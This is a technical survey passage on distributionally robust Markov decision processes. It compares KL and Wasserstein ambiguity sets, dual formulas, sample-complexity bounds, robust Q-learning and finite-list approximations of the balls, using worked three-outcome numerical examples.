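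Stopping the search early can underestimate the worst-case value but never overestimate it, because every λ and every β gives a valid lower bound. At β = 10 the KL formula gives 1.883 instead of 2.007, and at λ = 2 the Wasserstein formula gives 1.6 instead of 1.9. A list of models from inside the ball can overestimate the worst-case value, because it may leave out the worst models.

Most research on solvers aims at faster Bellman updates because there is no good way to solve the whole robust problem at once. An ordinary MDP can be solved as a single linear program, but *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) notes that no such linear program is known for robust MDPs. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) mentions a convex formulation from 2024, but its exponentially large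 coefficients make it impractical.

Ho and colleagues also speed up the update for s-rectangular sets, where the adversary has one budget per state and divides it among the actions. The agent may then need to randomise, and the update becomes a max–min problem over all actions together. To solve it, they pick a target value and compute, separately for each action, the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that brings the action's expected value down to the target. If these deviations add up to no more than the budget, the adversary can reach the target, and the next target is lower. Otherwise the next target is higher. In the three-outcome example, the smallest KL divergence that brings the mean down to 2.007 is 0.05, whereas the earlier calculation started from the divergence and found the mean.

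For an MDP with S states, A actions and KL ambiguity sets, Ho and colleagues report that updating all states takes time of order AS² log A, compared with AS² for an ordinary MDP and A³S³ for a general-purpose interior-point solver. These figures leave out logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy. The method assumes that the deviation measure is convex and zero only at the nominal distribution. The paper works out the details for two norms and two divergences, but not for the Wasserstein distance.

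Several fast algorithms with similar names solve a different problem, so their running times don't apply to a Wasserstein ball of next-state distributions. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018) gives exact updates in nearly linear time and also returns the worst distribution, but for sets that limit the sum of absolute changes in probability. Yu, Dai and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance in *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, but their ball contains distributions over transition models. The planner treats the true model as a random draw, whose distribution may differ from N equally weighted estimates of the model. The distance is between vectors of probabilities, so it ignores how far apart two states are. The running time grows linearly with N and the number of actions, and almost linearly with the number of states. Yu and colleagues report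 that the first-order method of 2020, which addresses the same problem, performs poorly when the discount factor is close to 1 or high accuracy is needed.

### Learning the worst case from samples

The calculations so far assume that P0 is known. If the learner can only sample from it, it can first estimate P0 and then plan with the KL formula. Wang and colleagues analyse this approach. They draw the same number of next states for every state–action pair, use the observed frequencies as the centre of the ball, and run value iteration.

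In the best earlier bound, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/p_min and to 1/(1−γ)^4. Wang and colleagues improve this for radii below 1. For radii smaller than both p_min and (1−γ)², their bound has the same order as for an ordinary MDP, with 1/(1−γ)^3 and no factor of 1/p_min. At γ = 0.9, this requires a radius below 0.01. For very large radii, where only the worst path matters, the learner only has to see each possible transition, so it needs on the order of 1/p_min samples per state-action pair, regardless of the accuracy required.

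The shared-budget version has a similar requirement. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a sample size of at least 12/p_min times a logarithmic term for its KL guarantee. If some transition has a nominal probability of 0.001, that is at least 12,000 samples before multiplying by the logarithmic term.

Another option is Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the value of each action in each state and moves that estimate a little towards a new target after every observed transition. The KL formula is awkward here because it contains the logarithm of an expectation. If the learner draws a single next state y and uses it in place of P0, the dual expression becomes g(y) − βρ, and its supremum is g(y). In the example these targets average 2.5, the nominal mean, so the learner gains no robustness. If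 it draws two next states each time and uses their frequencies, the targets average 2.26. The average approaches the correct value of 2.007 only as the number of draws grows. The error is always upward because the negative logarithm is convex, so too few samples make the learner less cautious than intended.

One remedy is multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines batches of random size so that their errors cancel on average. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) adds a threshold to it and reports needing fewer samples than earlier methods. By its account, the original multilevel method needs on the order of 1/p_min^5 samples and a method with fixed small batches needs 1/p_min^3, each multiplied by 1/(1−γ)^5. With p_min = 0.1, the p_min factors are 100,000 and 1,000. Variance reduction, which reuses a reference estimate to make the updates less noisy,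 lowers the power of 1/(1−γ) from five to four in Wang and colleagues' comparison. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) applies it to a setting where the adversary can perturb the rewards as well as the transitions. All these figures are upper bounds, and a method may need far fewer samples in practice.

The Wasserstein formula is easier to sample from, because for a fixed λ it is a plain expectation. Neufeld and Sester, in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, use this property. After observing a next state x, their algorithm moves the estimate towards

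min over y of ( g(y) + λ d(x,y)^q ) − λε^q

where g uses the current value estimates. In the example, with λ = 3, the targets for positions 0, 1 and 2 are −0.6, 2.4 and 3.4. Weighted by P0, they average exactly 1.9, so a single draw per update is enough once λ is right.

But at every step, the algorithm uses a numerical solver to find the λ that maximises an expectation under P0, so it needs this nominal distribution or an estimate of it. For finite state and action spaces, Neufeld and Sester prove that the estimates converge to the robust values with probability one, provided that the learner keeps visiting every state–action pair and that its step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

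The experiments are modest evidence for the method. In an inventory problem, a policy for a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 has lower costs than a KL-robust policy from an earlier paper in all but two of the tested demand settings. But Wasserstein and KL radii have no common scale, so the difference may come from how cautious each policy is rather than from the type of ball.

In another experiment, the agent uses the last five daily returns of Apple stock as the state and predicts which of four classes the next return will fall into. The ball covers only the newest return in the next state, since the agent already knows the other four. The robust policy is right on 27 of the 94 test days (28.7 per cent) and the non-robust one on 22 (23.4 per cent). Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and the difference between the two policies could easily be chance.

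### Policy gradients and neural networks

When the state space is large or continuous, a learner can't store a value for every state-action pair, so it has to adjust the parameters of a policy or a value function. *Policy Gradient Learning* covers problems with a finite horizon and randomised policies. These problems are difficult because changing the policy changes the values, which may change the worst-case distribution.

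Changing g to (0, 2, 4) in the example, with the W_1 radius still at 0.2, shows how abrupt this can be. Every move towards position 0 now lowers g by 2 per unit of distance, so many distributions share the worst mean of 1.6. If g at position 1 rises slightly, the only worst distribution is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). If it falls slightly, the only one is (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The worst-case value is continuous at this point, but its slope jumps.

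*Policy Gradient Learning* handles such points with one-sided derivatives. Each is the smallest or largest expected derivative of the later values over all the worst distributions, depending on the direction. If the dual multiplier and the transport plan are unique, and certain stability conditions hold, the result is an ordinary gradient. For finite spaces, the paper also gives an exact method that never lowers the worst-case value. Its limit points are policies that no small step can improve to first order, though they may not be optimal.

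For continuous states and a finite set of actions, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance. This adds a penalty to the transport cost, equal to δ times the KL divergence between the transport plan and a plan that draws x from P0 and y independently from a chosen prior distribution ν. Applying the earlier KL argument to the mass at each x gives the dual for q = 1:

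sup over λ > 0 of { −λδ E_{x∼P0}[ ln E_{y∼ν}[ exp( −(g(y) + λ d(x,y)) / (λδ) ) ] ] − λε }

The search for the best destination y is replaced by a smooth average over draws from ν, which is much easier to combine with a neural network. As δ goes to 0, the average approaches the minimum and the set approaches the Wasserstein ball.

The adversary can only use next states that the prior ν allows, so a careless choice of ν excludes models that the Wasserstein ball would contain. The Sinkhorn distance from P0 to itself is also generally not zero, so the nominal model falls outside its own ball if ε is too small. Lu and colleagues therefore have to assume that ε is large enough. They prove that the robust Bellman equation holds for this set, and they test the method on a toy problem and on a portfolio problem with S&P 500 data. The trained network is an approximation, so the algorithm does not give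 the exact worst case that the one-number search gives in a small problem.

### Where a list is still useful

When the state space is small and the nominal model is known, replacing a ball by a list makes little sense as a way to save computation. A list is easier to justify when the exact method doesn't apply or no longer has an advantage.

This can happen because the plausible models have a restricted form. The nominal distribution in the example, (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), is also the distribution of the number of heads in two fair coin tosses. Suppose the planner knows that the next state is such a count and is unsure only about the probability p of heads. The models within W_1 distance 0.2 are then those with p between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst is p = 0.4, which gives the distribution (0.36, 0.48, 0.16) and a mean of 2.08. The dual formula gives 1.9 because the full ball, as in the ten-coin game,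 also contains distributions of other forms. Restricting the ball to this family would remove the convexity that the duality argument relies on, but a planner can still list several values of p.

A list is also natural when the models exist only as simulators. Both dual formulas need a single nominal model at the centre of the ball, and Neufeld and Sester's algorithm also needs that model's probabilities. A planner with three simulators from three engineering teams may have neither, but can still draw next states from each simulator and compare the averages.

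Finally, the dual may be hard to evaluate. For a KL ball, small samples bias the answer upwards, and the number of samples the theory requires grows as the rarest transition becomes less likely. For a Wasserstein ball over continuous states, every sampled x requires a search for the y that minimizes g(y) + λd(x,y)^q. If g is a neural network, this search can get stuck in a local minimum and return a value that is too high. Stopping the search over λ early is then no longer guaranteed to give a lower bound on the worst case. A list avoids the search over y, but its worst case may differ from the ball's by an unknown amount.

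## Replacing a Wasserstein ball by a finite set

When there are finitely many states, a finite list of distributions can replace a Wasserstein ball without error. That list can be far too long to use, so planners consider approximate lists, but these can also be very long.

### The corners of the ball

A distribution P lies in the ball around P0 if some transport plan Γ turns P0 into P at a total cost of at most ε^q. With m states, a plan is a table of m² numbers that satisfy only linear conditions:

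Γ(x,y) ≥ 0 for all x and y

sum over y of Γ(x,y) = P0(x) for every x

sum over x and y of Γ(x,y) · d(x,y)^q ≤ ε^q

These conditions describe a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The new probability P(y) is the sum of Γ(x,y) over x, which is linear in the plan. The ball is therefore a projection of the polytope of plans, so it is also a polytope.

Every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners, so the convex hull of the corners is the whole ball. A list and its convex hull have the same worst expectation for every function g, so the list of corners gives the same Bellman operator as the ball. The corners depend on P0 and ε but not on the values, so the planner can compute them once and reuse them in every round.

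The three-outcome example has positions 0, 1 and 2, and its ball, centred at P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) with a W_1 radius of 0.2, has four corners. The table gives the mean of g at each corner for four functions g, with an asterisk at the smallest mean in each column.

| Corner | How it arises from P0 | g = (0, 3, 4) | g = (4, 1, 0) | g = (0, 1, 4) | g = (4, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 0.2 moves from 1 to 0 | 1.9* | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
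| (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) | 0.2 moves from 0 to 1 | 3.1 | 0.9* | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 0.2 moves from 2 to 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9* | 3.1 |
| (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) | 0.2 moves from 1 to 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9* |

For g = (0, 3, 4), the list gives 1.9, the same value as the dual formula. Each corner is the worst distribution for one of the functions, so a planner who doesn't know the values in advance can't drop any corner.

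### Why the number of corners explodes

The corners of the ball come from corners of the set of plans. A plan has to meet m conditions on the outgoing mass and one on the cost, so by a standard fact of linear programming, a corner plan has at most m + 1 positive entries. It sends each state's mass to a single destination, possibly the state itself, except that it may split one state's mass between two destinations.

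A similar result holds when the mass can move to infinitely many places. *Extreme points of a ball about a measure with finite support* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) proves that if P0 sits on n points, every corner of the ball sits on at most n + 2 points. This improves on Wozabal's (2012) bound of n + 3. Later work on Wasserstein balls around observed data used this structure extensively, according to *Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences* (2026).

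In the example, moving all of any state's mass would require a budget of at least 0.25, but the budget is 0.2. The corner plans are therefore the plan that moves nothing and the six plans that use the whole budget to move part of one state's mass to another state. Four of the six give the corners in the table. The other two move mass between positions 0 and 2, a distance of 2, so they can move only 0.1. Moving 0.1 from position 2 to position 0 gives (0.35, 0.50, 0.15), an equal mixture of the corners (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). Such extra distributions can stay on the list because, as Owhadi and Scovel point out, any set that contains all the corners and stays inside the ball gives the same optimum.

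The same reasoning gives a short exact list for any sufficiently small ball. Suppose the radius ε is too small to allow moving the whole mass of any state with positive probability to another state. For each such state x and each other state y, the planner moves a mass of (ε/d(x,y))^q from x to y and lists the resulting distribution. This gives at most m(m − 1) distributions. In the example, the rule works up to a radius of 0.25. It is much less useful when some outcomes are rare. In the game with ten fair coins, the probability of no heads is 1/1024, so the rule fails above a radius of about 0.001, far below the radii of 1 and 2 used in that game.

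Once the radius allows several whole moves, the adversary can choose which ones to make, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Suppose the states come in pairs at positions 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and so on, all with equal probability, and let the W_1 radius be 0.25. With 20 states, each has probability 0.05, so the adversary can empty one state into its partner in five of the ten pairs. It can choose the five pairs in 252 ways and the directions in 32 ways, which gives 8,064 distributions. Each is a corner of the ball, because it is the only worst distribution for the function g that equals 1 at the emptied states, 0 at their partners and 0.5 everywhere else. With 40 states and the same radius, there are 189,190,144 corners of this kind, and the ball has others too.

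### A grid of probabilities

A planner can list all distributions on a regular grid, where every probability is a multiple of 1/n, and keep those in the ball W_q(P, P0) ≤ ε, instead of looking for the ball's corners. Sester and Decker use this construction to prove that finite sets can approximate a Wasserstein ball as closely as desired.

All the listed distributions belong to the ball, so the worst expectation over the list is never below the worst expectation over the ball. To limit the error, Sester and Decker show that every P in the ball has a listed distribution nearby. Their proof starts with a rounding rule. Multiply each probability by n and round down, then hand out the missing units, one each, to the states with the largest fractional parts. Each probability changes by at most 1/n, so the absolute changes add up to at most m/n. The surplus mass travels at most D, the largest distance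 between any two states. Rounding therefore moves a distribution by a W_q distance of at most

d_n = D · m^(1/q) / n^(1/q)

Rounding alone isn't enough, because it can push a distribution out of the ball. For n = 8, multiplying the corner (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) by 8 gives 3.6, 2.4 and 2. Rounding these down leaves one unit over, which goes to position 0, and the result is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This distribution is at distance 0.25 from P0, which puts it outside the ball, so it is not on the list. Distributions near the boundary are most at risk, and the worst cases usually lie there.

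Sester and Decker therefore pull P towards the centre before rounding it. They replace P by the mixture

R = (1 − λ) P + λ P0, with λ = 1 − (1 − d_n/ε)^q

Carrying out a fraction 1 − λ of the plan that turns P0 into P is enough to turn P0 into R. This multiplies the transport cost by 1 − λ, and therefore multiplies the distance, which is the q-th root of the cost, by (1 − λ)^(1/q) = 1 − d_n/ε. R is then at most ε − d_n from P0. Rounding moves R by at most d_n, so the rounded distribution is still in the ball. This works only if d_n is smaller than ε.

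The pull moves P by at most λε in W_1 distance, which is at most q·d_n because λ is at most q·d_n/ε. Rounding adds at most d_n, because W_1 is never larger than W_q. The listed distribution is therefore within a W_1 distance of (q + 1)d_n of P.

If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then two distributions at W_1 distance w have expectations of g that differ by at most L·w. Here g is the reward plus γ times the value, so L is at most L_r + γL_V, where L_r and L_V are the corresponding limits for the reward and for the ball's value function. The one-step gap δ between list and ball is therefore at most

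(L_r + γL_V) · (q + 1) · d_n

Over the whole horizon, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Halving the bound requires doubling n for q = 1 but quadrupling it for q = 2, because moving even a tiny mass across the state space produces a noticeable W_2 distance. With the three outcomes and a radius of 0.2, d_n falls below the radius at n = 31 for q = 1, but only at n = 301 for q = 2.

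### The grid in the three-outcome example

For q = 1 and g = (0, 3, 4), the exact worst mean is 1.9 and the nominal mean is 2.5. The grid gives the following results.

| n | Grid distributions | Of these, in the ball | Worst mean over the list | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 2.500 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 | 2.000 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 45 | 5 | 2.125 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 66 | 12 | 2.000 | 0.100 |
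| 20 | 231 | 41 | 1.900 | 0 |
| 30 | 496 | 84 | 1.933 | 0.033 |

At n = 4, the only grid distribution in the ball is P0 itself, so the list adds no robustness. At n = 10, the worst listed distribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which lies on the boundary of the ball but not at a corner. At n = 20, the grid contains all four corners, so the error is zero for every g and the other 37 distributions on the list are unnecessary.

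A finer grid can bring the error back, as happens at n = 30, because 0.45 is not a multiple of 1/30. Doubling n never makes the result worse, since the new grid contains the old one. But a planner who doubles n until the answer stops changing could stop too early, because n = 5 and n = 10 give the same wrong value.

The theoretical bound is far larger than these errors. Here D = 2, m = 3 and L = 3, so the bound on the gap is 36/n, and it applies only when n ≥ 31. For n up to 60, the bound is at least 0.6, the gap from using the nominal model alone. The bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only once n reaches 360, which requires a list of 10,513 distributions, although the list already achieves that error at n = 5.

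A sharper bound on the mass moved by rounding removes part of this looseness. The rounding rule assigns the k leftover units to the entries with the k largest fractional parts, whose average is at least k/m. It therefore moves at most k(1 − k/m)/n of mass, which never exceeds m/(4n). For q = 1, this reduces d_n and the final bound to a quarter of their previous values, so n = 90 is enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The bound is still loose because it must hold for every centre and every g with the same L.

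### How the grid grows with the number of states

Choosing a grid distribution means dividing n units among m states, and there are C(n+m−1, m−1) ways to do that, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With n = 20, there are 231 grid distributions for three states and 30,045,015 for the 11 states of the ten-coin game.

Even that grid is too coarse for the bound. The coin game has D = 10 and m = 11, so for q = 1 and a ball of radius 1, the original bound applies only when n is at least 111. At n = 111, the grid has about 127 trillion distributions. With the smaller rounding constant, the bound applies when n is at least 28, and the grid at n = 28 has about 470 million distributions.

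The planner must also check which grid distributions lie in the ball. In general, this requires solving a transport problem with m² variables for each distribution. When the states lie on a line and q = 1, each check is faster because W_1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities, each multiplied by the distance to the next state. The number of checks stays the same. In the coin game, each step of the dual search over λ takes at most 121 comparisons, so the dual search needs far less computation than the grid.

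Sester and Decker present the construction as a proof that finite lists can approximate the ball, and they don't claim that it is an efficient replacement for specialised Wasserstein solvers in high dimensions.

### Continuous states

If the state can be any point of an interval or a cube, the Wasserstein ball generally has infinitely many corners, because the adversary can move mass to any of infinitely many points. When P0 is supported on finitely many points, the result of Owhadi and Scovel still applies, so each corner is a simple distribution.

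The usual remedy is to choose finitely many support points and consider only distributions on them. Let β be the largest distance from any state to the nearest support point. Moving all mass to the nearest support points then changes a distribution by at most β in W_1. Liu, Yuan and Zhang, in *Discrete Approximation Scheme in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a reason to use W_1 rather than total variation. Total variation ignores how far apart the states are, so a discrete distribution and a continuous one are always as far apart as possible, however fine the discretisation.

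Their theorem states that every distribution in a W_1 ball is within 2β of a distribution in the discretised ball. The proof is close to the one for the grid, except that it rounds the distribution before pulling it towards P0. The pulled distribution is a mixture with P0, so it has all its mass on the support points only if P0 does. The theorem omits this condition, but without it the discretised ball can be empty, as happens when P0 puts all its mass on a point further than ε from every support point. Pulling before rounding, as Sester and Decker do, gives the same 2β bound without the condition, provided that β is below ε.

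Lei and Mehrotra (2024), in *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models*, claim the 2β bound for W_q balls of every order. Their proof equates a W_q ball with a W_1 ball of suitable radius, but the inequality they use shows only that the W_1 ball lies inside the W_q ball. In the three-outcome example, the W_2 ball of radius 0.2 contains distributions at a W_1 distance of 0.04 from its center, while the W_1 ball that should equal it has radius at most 0.02. The proof therefore holds only for q = 1. For higher orders, pulling before rounding gives a bound of (q + 1)β, again if β is below ε.

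Liu and colleagues also cover balls with extra conditions on averages, for instance when the planner knows the mean of the next state. The error is still proportional to β, but the constant is larger and depends on the conditions. Here they do require P0 to belong to the discretised set.

A discretised ball is still an infinite set, because the probabilities on the support points can vary continuously. The planner needs a second step, either finding the corners of the set or putting a grid on the probabilities, and the errors of the two steps add up. Suppose the state in the running example can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and g changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. Placing support points 0.1 apart gives β = 0.05, and the discretisation causes a gap of at most 0.3. With these 21 points, the probability grid with n = 20 has about 138 billion distributions. Placing the points 0.01 apart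 lowers this bound on the gap to 0.03, but the grid with the same n has about 10^28 distributions.

In higher dimensions, β itself shrinks slowly as support points are added. Lei and Mehrotra quote a limit theorem for K support points drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. When K is large, K(2β)^d is close to ln K + (d − 1) ln ln K. For a unit cube and 1,000 points, this gives a β of about 0.05 in two dimensions and 0.34 in ten. But they report that 500 to 1,000 points were enough in their own ten-dimensional problems, so the worst-case bound is probably pessimistic here too.

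### Is there a cleverer list?

The grid is only one way to choose distributions so that every member of the ball is near one of them. The covering number is the smallest number of distributions needed to put every member within a given distance of one of them.

For Wasserstein distances, covering numbers grow exponentially with the number of cells into which the planner divides the state space. Suppose we cut a unit cube in d dimensions into K cells of side w and spread the probability evenly over their centres. We then group the cells into neighbouring pairs and, in each pair, shift all the probability to one of the two cells. There are 2^(K/2) ways to do this, and each resulting distribution is at a W_1 distance of w/2 from the even one. Any two that disagree in at least a quarter of the pairs are at least w/4 apart, so no member of the finite set can be closer than w/8 to both. By a standard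 argument from coding theory, we can choose a number of these distributions that grows exponentially with K, such that every two disagree at least this much. The finite set needs a separate member for each of them if it is to come closer than w/8 to them all. Halving w multiplies K, and therefore the exponent, by 2^d.

Published results agree with this. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) studies how closely private synthetic data can resemble real data. Its result for distributions on the unit cube implies that a W_1 ball of radius 2s can contain N distributions that are pairwise more than s apart, with log N growing like (1/s)^d. *Quantitative concentration inequalities for empirical measures on non-compact spaces* gives an upper bound on covering numbers for W_p distances on any bounded space, in terms of the number of small balls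 needed to cover the space itself.

The worst expectation over a list depends only on the list's convex hull, however, so the list doesn't have to cover the ball. The four corners in the three-outcome example are all at distance 0.2 from P0, so they cover the ball badly, but they give every worst expectation exactly. Covering numbers therefore give the length a list may need if the planner relies on closeness alone, but a shorter list may be enough.

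But even with this freedom, some balls require exponentially long lists. Take the paired states again, now with k pairs and a W_1 radius of 0.5, and let g be 1 at one state of each pair and 0 at the other. There are 2^k such functions. For each one, the nominal mean is 0.5, and the adversary can lower it to 0 by moving all the mass off the states where g is 1. The pairs are far apart, so a distribution in the ball can shift at most 1/18 of its mass between pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it then lowers the mean to 0.25 or less for at most a fraction e^(−0.098k) of the functions. A list from inside the ball that gives at least half of the ball's protection for every such g must therefore have more than 18,000 distributions for 200 states and more than 300 million for 400.

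## Replacing a KL ball by a finite set

On finitely many states, a Wasserstein ball has finitely many corners, and replacing the ball with those corners introduces no error. A KL ball has a curved boundary when the nominal model allows at least three outcomes, so any finite set leaves some error unless the ball contains every distribution on those outcomes. The size of that error depends mainly on whether the chosen distributions lie on the ball's boundary or in its interior.

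### Why the boundary is curved

With two outcomes, a KL ball is an interval, and its two endpoints can replace it without error. In the example with Start, Good and Bad, action a1 reaches Good with a nominal probability of 0.7. The KL ball of radius 0.05 around this distribution contains exactly the distributions that reach Good with a probability between 0.550 and 0.837. Any expectation is linear in that probability, so its minimum over the ball is at one of the endpoints.

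With more than two outcomes, the ball has infinitely many corners, because every distribution with a divergence of exactly ρ is one. The divergence D(P‖P0) is strictly convex in P, so an equal mixture of two different distributions in the ball has a divergence strictly below ρ. A distribution with a divergence of exactly ρ therefore can't be a mixture of other members of the ball. An exact list would need to include every corner.

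The exception is a ball with a radius of at least ln(1/p_min), where p_min is again the smallest positive probability in P0. The point masses on the outcomes with positive probability under P0 then form an exact list. In the three-outcome example, with P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), the minimum radius is 1.386, far above the 0.05 used so far.

For small radii, the divergence is close to a quadratic:

D(P‖P0) ≈ ½ · sum over x of (P(x) − P0(x))² / P0(x)

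The ball is then nearly an ellipsoid, and dividing each change in probability by √P0(x) turns it into a sphere of radius √(2ρ). The worst-case expectation of g is roughly its nominal mean minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation under P0. With g = (0, 3, 4), the standard deviation is 1.5, so the approximation gives 2.5 − 0.316 × 1.5 = 2.026, compared with the exact value of 2.007.

### A grid inside the ball

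One way to build a finite set is to take the distributions whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/n and keep those inside the KL ball. Sester and Decker prove that such grids work for Wasserstein balls but have no theorem for KL balls. The bound below adapts their method, which pulls a distribution towards the centre of the ball before rounding it.

Let m be the number of outcomes with positive probability under P0, and let P be any distribution in the ball. Pulling P toward P0 gives R = (1 − λ)P + λP0. Because D is convex and D(P0‖P0) = 0, the divergence of R from P0 is at most (1 − λ)ρ. The rounded distribution therefore stays in the ball if rounding adds at most λρ to the divergence.

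Rounding a probability near zero can change the KL divergence more than rounding a larger one, because each outcome x contributes p ln(p/P0(x)), and the slope of this term goes to minus infinity as p goes to 0. Cutting a probability from 1/n to 0 raises the term by (1/n) ln(nP0(x)). When p is well away from zero, a change of 1/n alters the term only by a fixed multiple of 1/n. If n is at least e/p_min, no outcome adds more than (ln n)/n, so rounding raises the divergence by at most m(ln n)/n. Choosing λ = m(ln n)/(nρ) keeps the rounded distribution in the ball, provided λ is at most 1.

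To bound the effect on the expectation, the planner can use Pinsker's inequality, which states that the absolute differences between P and P0 add up to at most √(2D(P‖P0)). Every expectation over the ball is therefore within √(ρ/2) times the range of g from the nominal mean, where the range is the largest value minus the smallest. The pull changes the expectation by at most λ times that amount, and rounding moves at most m/(4n) of the mass. Together they give a one-step gap of at most

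(range of g) · (m/n) · ( ln n / √(2ρ) + 1/4 )

The corresponding Wasserstein bound for q = 1 shrinks like 1/n, without the logarithm. The logarithm also disappears for a KL ball in which all probabilities stay above a positive minimum. Removing outcome x requires a divergence of at least −ln(1 − P0(x)), which is 0.288 for an outcome with nominal probability 0.25. At ρ = 0.05, no distribution in the example's ball has a probability below 0.123, so the slope is bounded and rounding adds only a multiple of 1/n. But if P0 gives some outcome a probability of 1 per cent, a radius of 0.0101 lets the adversary remove it. *Volume-Refined Achievability and Converse Approximations for Noisy Permutation Channels* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the same difficulty by assuming that all transition probabilities are positive, which keeps the probabilities it works with above a fixed minimum and makes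 the KL divergence comparable to squared Euclidean distance.

For g = (0, 3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the grid gives these results:

| n | Worst distribution on the list | Its mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 2.500 | 0.493 |
| 5 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 2.600 | 0.593 |
| 8 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 2.125 | 0.118 |
| 10 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 2.300 | 0.293 |
| 20 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.15) | 2.100 | 0.093 |
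| 40 | (0.375, 0.45, 0.175) | 2.050 | 0.043 |
| 100 | (0.39, 0.43, 0.18) | 2.010 | 0.003 |

At n = 5 the list has a single member, whose mean is higher than the nominal mean. A planner using this list would be less cautious than one who ignored the uncertainty. Adding P0 to every list prevents this. As with the Wasserstein grid, the theoretical bound is very loose. It guarantees an error of 0.1 only from about n = 3,100, while for this g the list already achieves it at n = 20. At n = 100 the grid has more than 500 members in the ball, but most are unnecessary because they lie in the interior and are not the worst distribution for any g.

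### Reweightings on the boundary

A shorter list contains only boundary points. For any function h that is not constant, the worst distribution in a small enough ball is the exponential reweighting P_β derived earlier, with h in place of g. Including this distribution makes the list exact for h and for every function ah + b with a > 0, since positive scaling and adding a constant do not change which distribution is worst.

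With three outcomes, the remaining choices of h form a circle, and the planner can space N of them evenly:

h_k = cos(2πk/N) · (−√2, 0, √2) + sin(2πk/N) · (1, −1, 1), for k = 0, …, N − 1

Under P0, the two functions in this formula have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so every h_k also has mean 0 and variance 1. For N = 8, the first reweighting is (0.374, 0.475, 0.151), the distribution of the number of heads in two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.389. The function g = (0, 3, 4) lies about 19 degrees from h_0 on the circle, and the first reweighting gives g the smallest mean on the list, 2.030, with an error of 0.023. The grid with n = 40 has roughly 90 members in the ball and an error of 0.043.

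A planner who doesn't know g in advance needs the largest error over all functions. When the ball is small, a list member at an angle φ from g lowers the mean by √(2ρ) · cos φ standard deviations, and the worst g lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/N. For functions with a standard deviation of 1.5, the largest error is then

1.5 · √(2ρ) · (1 − cos(π/N))

This estimate puts the largest error at 0.036 for 8 points, 0.009 for 16 and 0.002 for 32, so doubling the number of points divides the error by about four. At ρ = 0.05 the ball is not quite an ellipse, and the estimate is somewhat too low. The largest error for 8 points is about 0.043.

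### A list from outside the ball

The grid and the reweightings both lie inside the ball, so they can only overestimate the worst-case expectation. To get a list that can only underestimate it, the planner can use Pinsker's inequality again. The inequality implies that the KL ball lies within the L1 ball, the set of distributions whose absolute differences from P0 add up to at most √(2ρ). The L1 ball is a polytope, so its vertices form such a list. It is also a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius √(ρ/2) if any two distinct outcomes are at distance 1.

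As with small Wasserstein balls, each corner therefore comes from moving a mass of √(ρ/2) from one outcome to another. In the example this mass is 0.158, and every outcome has a larger nominal probability, so there are six corners. The worst corner for g = (0, 3, 4) moves mass from position 2 to position 0 and gives (0.408, 0.500, 0.092). Its mean is 1.868, which is 0.139 below the exact value of 2.007, and its KL divergence from P0 is 0.108, more than twice the radius. With m outcomes there are m(m − 1) corners as long as every outcome has a nominal probability of at least √(ρ/2). If some outcomes are rarer, the number of corners can grow exponentially with m, as it does for larger Wasserstein balls.

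Shrinking the radius does not reduce this list's relative error. The L1 ball lowers the mean of g by √(ρ/2) times the range of g, while a small KL ball lowers it by about √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. The ratio is the range divided by twice the standard deviation, or 4/3 in the example. It equals 1 only if g takes two values, each with nominal probability one half. The outer list is most pessimistic relative to the KL ball when the bad outcome is rare. If g is 0 at an outcome with nominal probability 0.01 and 1 everywhere else, the ratio is about 5.

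To get a tighter outer list, the planner can use the one-number search to compute the exact worst mean of each of several functions h, then keep only the distributions under which every h has a mean at least as large as its worst mean. Each condition defines a half-space whose boundary touches the ball, and the corners of the intersection form the list. With the eight functions h_k, the worst corner for g is (0.400, 0.423, 0.177), where the mean of g is 1.978. Combined with the eight reweightings, this list bounds the exact worst mean of g between 1.978 and 2.030.

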